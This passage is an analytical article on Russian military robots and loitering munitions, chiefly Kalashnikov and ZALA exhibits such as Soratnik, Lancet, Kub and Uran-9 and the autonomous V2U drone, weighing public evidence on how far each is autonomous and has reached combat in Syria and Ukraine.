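At Army-2018 Kalashnikov moved from a single intelligent gun to a network of weapons. Samuel Bendett, an American researcher who specialises in Russian military robots, described the system in *Russia Is Giving the World a Preview* (2018), written during the forum. It linked weapons in a "single information space" and used a neural network to distribute orders. After a target was confirmed, the system sent the target's coordinates to machine-gun modules, the Soratnik unmanned ground vehicle, assault boats and special forces, and one or more of them would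 then attack.

To hand over a target in this way, the system needs the observing camera's position and direction, and the distance to the target. If the direction is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of a target 1,000 metres away will be off by about 17 metres. The receiving gun therefore has to find the target again in its own image, which may be why the modules had what Kalashnikov called "an intelligent target identification system".

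It is less clear why distributing the orders needed a neural network. There are only 24 ways to assign four targets to four guns, one each, and an ordinary program can compare them all instantly. A network might help in a large and confusing situation, but Kalashnikov is not known to have explained what its network contributed. It is also unclear from Bendett's account whether a person or the software confirmed the target, the same ambiguity as in July 2017 but on a larger scale.

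Bendett noted that no follow-up information about the 2017 modules had appeared until that week. Kalashnikov had hoped to mass-produce them in 2018, so one would expect news of trials or orders in the meantime. The new system seems to have been a prototype at best, and Bendett's report mentions no target that it hit.

### Soratnik

Soratnik is better documented than anything else in this group. Kalashnikov introduced the tracked vehicle at Army-2016 in September and said it had built it on the Defence Ministry's instructions. The company's announcement, in Army Recognition's *Kalashnikov Concern unveils new Soratnik armed UGV at Army 2016* (2016), describes a remotely controlled vehicle with a remotely operated turret.

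In February 2017 Krivoruchko called the exhibit an experimental model and said he expected the first production vehicle that year. Sputnik's *Russian Army to Put Into Service Soratnik Combat Robots in 2017* (2017) reported this as a plan to equip the army. By August Bendett had reported in The National Interest's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Are on the Move* (2017) that the company did not intend to mass-produce Soratnik and would use it as a test-bed for other robots. Either the plan had changed within six months or Krivoruchko had been too optimistic.

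Kalashnikov announced in January 2018 that Soratnik had passed trials "maximally close to a real combat environment" in temperatures above 30 degrees. The vehicle reached 40 kilometres an hour and could work up to 10 kilometres from its operator. TASS's *Russia tests robotic strike vehicle in conditions close to real combat* adds that its gun module could detect, track and destroy targets "on its own". The company's statement did not say where the trials took place. Almost a year earlier, Sputnik had reported combat tests in Syria, and a YouTube video made the same claim, but The National Interest's *Russia Tests New "Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle" in Near Combat Conditions* (2018) found the available pictures inconclusive. Bendett thought a test in Syria was possible and said that the Russian military had not yet put such vehicles into service.

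The company kept working on Soratnik. The Firearm Blog covered its trials in extreme cold alongside another unmanned vehicle, Nakhlebnik. In February 2019, Interfax reported that Soratnik's possible uses included carrying ammunition and evacuating the wounded.

In *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, Bendett (2024) lists Soratnik among the prototypes that the Defence Ministry tested before the invasion. This is outside evidence for the vehicle, which the neural-network module lacks. But he also writes that all Russian ground robots of that period were controlled by operators fairly close by, and that the army had very few of each. As of May 2024, the last date for which Soratnik's status is known, Russia had neither deployed nor tested it in Ukraine.

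## Which exhibits reached the battlefield

Kalashnikov introduced ZALA's Lancet loitering munition at Army-2019. Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019) described it as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target" and reported that testing was complete. Kalashnikov's general director, Dmitriev, made a more modest claim, reported by Army Recognition, that a television guidance unit let an operator control the weapon even in the last stage of flight.

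The larger version, the Lancet-3, weighed 12 kilograms, carried a 3-kilogram payload and had a stated range of 40 kilometres. It could fly for 40 minutes at 80 to 110 kilometres an hour. Flying 40 kilometres at the lower speed takes half an hour and leaves ten minutes for searching, so the operators need to know roughly where the target is before launch.

### The Lancet in Ukraine

Russian forces have used the Lancet in Ukraine since the summer of 2022, mainly against artillery, radars, antennas and supply vehicles. Russian open-source trackers had counted about 4,000 Lancet strikes by April 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026). A ZALA reconnaissance drone usually guides the Lancet to its target and relays the control signal.

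The most detailed figures come from LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks losses in the war. By January 2025 it had counted 2,806 Lancets used, with 738 targets destroyed and 1,444 damaged, according to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025). Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* used the same data to report that May 2024 had been the busiest month up to then.

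The 77 per cent hit rate is probably too high. Trackers presumably rely on strike videos, and drone units have little reason to publish misses. Many launches also seem to go uncounted. The totals rose by about 1,200 between January 2025 and April 2026, or 80 a month, but *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, puts Lancet launches in September 2025 alone at roughly 400. However, LostArmour's percentage counts 417 strikes with no confirmed result as failures, and some may have been hits.

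The maker's tally deserves less trust. ZALA Aero says the Lancet has destroyed more than 500 tanks, but LostArmour's count of destroyed targets of every kind was only 738 in January 2025, and the most common targets were howitzers and self-propelled guns. DefenseMirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* gives numbers similar to ZALA Aero's but calls them "hits", which is more believable.

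Despite these doubts, the Lancet has reached the battlefield and done serious harm. Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment and has no reason to promote a Kalashnikov product, told Ukrainska Pravda that "we all know how much damage the enemy's Lancets have caused us". The Ukrainian defence-technology agency Brave1 says interceptor drones have since made the Lancet less effective.

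### How much the Lancet does alone

Investigators have found a small Nvidia Jetson computer in Lancet wreckage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* says this module lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously. Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson in Lancet debris from central Kyiv, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack*. A Jetson can run a neural network that recognises vehicles, but the hardware alone doesn't show whether the software searches for targets or only follows one that a person has chosen.

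ZALA's head, Alexander Zakharov, rejected the label "artificial intelligence" in a July 2023 television interview. Israel Noticias quotes him as saying that the drone uses specific algorithms and decision-making processes. The distinction is unclear, since a neural network is also an algorithm, but a company trying to exaggerate its AI would be unlikely to make it.

The software is probably most useful during the final approach. An operator marks a vehicle in the video, and the program tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame, steering the drone to keep it in view. If jamming cuts the radio link 300 metres from the target, a Lancet flying at 110 kilometres an hour needs another ten seconds to arrive. In that time a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres, so a drone that simply flew straight on would miss.

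The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes reported glitches in the Lancet-3's automatic lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024. In one video it describes, the drone locked onto an armoured vehicle and then turned away at the last moment.

Bondar found a Lancet operator who said he could switch on an AI helper called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. She traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA's civilian drones use to inspect energy sites and spot fires. Ukrainian specialists doubted that AI had guided one well-publicised strike on a fast naval drone, because the flight path looked to them like the work of a human pilot right up to impact.

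According to Bondar, a reconnaissance drone usually sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target, and the Lancet then receives the target's coordinates and picture. The 2019 advertisement was therefore half right at best, while Dmitriev described the weapon accurately. The Lancet can probably hit a target by itself once someone has selected it, but there is no good evidence that it finds its own targets.

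### The Kub and the newer export models

ZALA's earlier loitering munition, the Kub, debuted at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2019 and also reached the battlefield. In February 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian Defence Ministry adviser who examines downed drones, named it among the Russian types that carry mesh modems, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Molniya drones now seen carrying same equipment as Shahed drones* (2026). These radios extend the range of remote control by relaying signals between drones, so their presence suggests that operators still want to stay in contact with the Kub. No strike count like LostArmour's is known for it.

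Kalashnikov announced a new version, the Kub-10ME, in a social media post on 22 May 2026. The company claims it has a range of more than 100 kilometres, a warhead of about 10 kilograms and a homing seeker with AI support. In August its chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, said the drone would "soon appear on the frontline". Rozouvan (2026), in *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition ‘soon to appear on frontline'*, noted that the accompanying video seemed to show only the front half of the aircraft. It was also unclear whether the drone needs a second aircraft to relay its signal at full range. If it does, its longest missions depend on a radio link that Ukrainian forces can attack.

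ZALA showed an upgraded Lancet-E at the 2025 Dubai Air Show and advertised longer ranges, DefenseMirror reported. Buyers can now compare ZALA's claims about the Lancet with three years of combat footage, whereas in 2019 they had only the company's word. The Kub-10ME's AI seeker has no such record yet and, as of August 2026, had only been announced. Kalashnikov's track record on announced dates is a reason to wait for wreckage before concluding that the seeker has been used in combat.

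### Uran-9

The Uran-9 performed much worse on the battlefield. This 12-tonne tracked robot, with a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, appeared at Army-2016 and went to Syria in May 2017, according to Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran 9 tank robot in Syria* (2018). In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, described the trial at a conference in St Petersburg.

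Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings and briefly lost control of it 17 times. The advertised control range was 2.9 kilometres. Army Recognition adds that two more failures lasted up to an hour and a half, that the cannon had trouble firing, and that the robot could not shoot while moving. UNITED24 Media's *From Hype to Humiliation* quotes Anisimov's verdict that the robot was "not capable of performing the assigned tasks".

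Army Recognition also gives a control range of 33 to 54 metres around high-rise buildings. This seems more likely to be a conversion error with a misplaced decimal point than a separate measurement, because 300 to 500 metres is about 330 to 550 yards.

Even a short loss of control is dangerous. UNITED24 Media lists the robot's off-road speed as 15 miles an hour, so it could travel 400 metres in a minute unless it stopped itself. If it did stop, it would be a stationary target carrying four missiles.

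Some observers doubted that the Uran-9 had fought in Syria. SOFREP's *Russia claims its unmanned drone tank has seen combat in Syria* pointed out that nobody had reported seeing it there, even though its backers wanted publicity to help export sales. Bendett was also doubtful. Anisimov's account, which the American Foreign Policy Council called a "candid admission", makes some kind of trial there likely, because a ministry researcher had no obvious reason to invent failures.

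The Uran-9 was back on display at Army-2019. Its manufacturer said it had solved all the problems the robot had in Syria, but Bendett told C4ISRNET that only actual combat could prove this. No such proof is known. It is unclear whether the manufacturer belonged to Rostec at the time of the Syrian trial, so the Uran-9 is better evidence about Russian ground robots in general than about Rostec.

### Ground robots at the wartime forums

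Converting a crewed vehicle is a safer way to build a ground robot, because soldiers can still drive it if the link fails. The Paladin, shown at Army-2019 and based on the BMP-3 infantry vehicle, had seats for a full crew, remote control and an autonomous mode. Bendett thought the autonomous mode was probably waypoint navigation, in which the vehicle follows a series of map points that someone has entered. That would spare an operator some steering, but it does not involve recognising an enemy.

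A robotic BMP-3 was on show again at Army-2022, six months into the full-scale invasion. Rostec showed the small Depesha platform at Army-2024. A Defence Ministry official said there that designers had changed the robots after soldiers criticised them, and that the robots used AI because jamming cuts off remote control.

This explanation makes technical sense, since the Uran-9 had lost its link among buildings even without any reported jamming, and in Ukraine both armies jam constantly. But the explanation does not establish that the AI worked. The Institute for the Study of War found that both Russia and Ukraine had trouble applying machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and that both turned to drones on fibre-optic cables instead. The Depesha, a ground robot, can also be controlled by wire.

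If soldiers did criticise the robots, at least some soldiers had handled working machines, which would put these exhibits well ahead of Igorek. But the official was speaking at a display of the robots and had good reason to present them as battle-tested. Neither the robotic BMP-3 nor the Depesha has a public combat record comparable with the Lancet's, and no dated strike counts or examined wreckage are known for either.

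The least fulfilled AI promise at Army-2024 may have come from Kronshtadt, a privately held drone maker outside Rostec. Since 2021 it had been promoting Grom, an unmanned aircraft meant to command a swarm of up to ten small drones that could divide tasks among themselves. At the 2024 forum the company showed a revised airframe. Bondar found no public evidence of the swarm in use, and Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS consulted had not encountered it. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

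### The V2U, a drone without a known maker

Bondar judges that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The system is the V2U, a small propeller-driven drone with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Beskrestnov was reporting 30 to 50 V2Us a day.

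V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, through which an operator could fly them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so no one could control them after launch. This supports the case that they were fully autonomous.

The V2U is also said to choose what to attack. Its lack of a modem alone doesn't show this, because an old-fashioned cruise missile also flies to fixed coordinates without an operator. The V2U carries a Jetson computer that reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition network. Beskrestnov says data from downed Russian drones includes the names of objects the network can recognise, among them "tank", "car" and "locomotive" (reported by RT, September 2026). A drone flying to fixed coordinates would have little use for such a list.

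The most dramatic evidence of V2U autonomy is inconclusive. In May 2025, by Beskrestnov's account, seven V2Us detected vehicles and people near a parcel depot and a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk, formed a circle and attacked. Bondar treats this as a sign of autonomous target selection and group decisions, but V2Us still carried modems then, so operators could have directed some or all of the attack. The idea that the drones recognise one another by coloured markings on their wings is, as Bondar acknowledges, an inference.

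The drones' added storage is more likely to hold terrain images than the larger neural networks Beskrestnov infers. He says storage has risen from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, but a YOLOv5 network fits into a few hundred megabytes. Ukrainian intelligence had already suggested that the V2U finds its way by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the ground.

Much of the public evidence on the V2U comes from this one expert, whom Ukrainian, American and Russian outlets all quote. His examination of the wreckage gives his account considerable weight, but he has also been urging Ukraine to catch up. RT used his comments for a triumphant article about Russian superiority. The basic finding still looks sound. By July 2026 he was reporting similar equipment on the much cheaper Molniya drone along the whole front, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed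 integration next* (2026). Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

None of this can be credited to Rostec on present evidence. Long War Journal says it is unclear who makes the V2U, and Bondar's case study does not name a maker. The drone's first known public appearance was at a "Tanker Day" event in Kazan in September 2024, where tank school cadets posed with it. It is not known to have appeared on a Rostec stand.

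Volunteers first built the Molniya in garages, and a company called Sudoplatov later took over production with government money. The basic model reportedly cost about $300, against roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version and 400 Lancets. Kalashnikov seems to have recognised that new ideas were coming from volunteers. In August 2025 it agreed with Project Archangel, a volunteer drone network, to select independent designers' drones for larger production.

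### The analysts and the mockers

In February 2021 the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, published *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* by Allik, Fahey and colleagues. They argued that Russia was seriously preparing for robotic warfare and that its approach to innovation tolerated risk and failure, though they acknowledged that Western observers dismissed some of the machines as a "Potemkin village" display.

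The Lancet supports Allik and colleagues' view, having gone from a forum stand to mass use in about three years. The Uran-9 does too, though less flatteringly. The army tried it in a war zone, and a ministry researcher then described its faults to an audience. An organisation interested only in appearances would not have sent the robot there. Allik and colleagues also expected autonomy to grow gradually and unevenly, with different levels for movement, observation and attack. The Lancet fits this well, since it relies on people to choose targets and on software for the last few seconds.

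The study focused heavily on the ideas of the General Staff and Russian military theorists, but cheap parts, jamming and soldiers' complaints have mattered more in the war. Bondar found that Russia's most successful drone projects often began outside the formal arms industry and that the state paid to expand them once they had worked in battle. An analyst who followed only official doctrine and the forum's exhibits would have missed the Molniya drone.

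Tyler Rogoway and the other writers who ridiculed Igorek were right about that machine, and the same suspicion was warranted for the Uran-9 and Kalashnikov's neural-network gun module. But Rogoway was wrong to treat a robot army as a fantasy that only gullible reporters believed. Within four years of his article, Russian troops were using an unmanned Kalashnikov weapon against Ukrainian guns. It had drawn far less ridicule than Igorek because it was small, had no legs and needed an operator to choose its targets.
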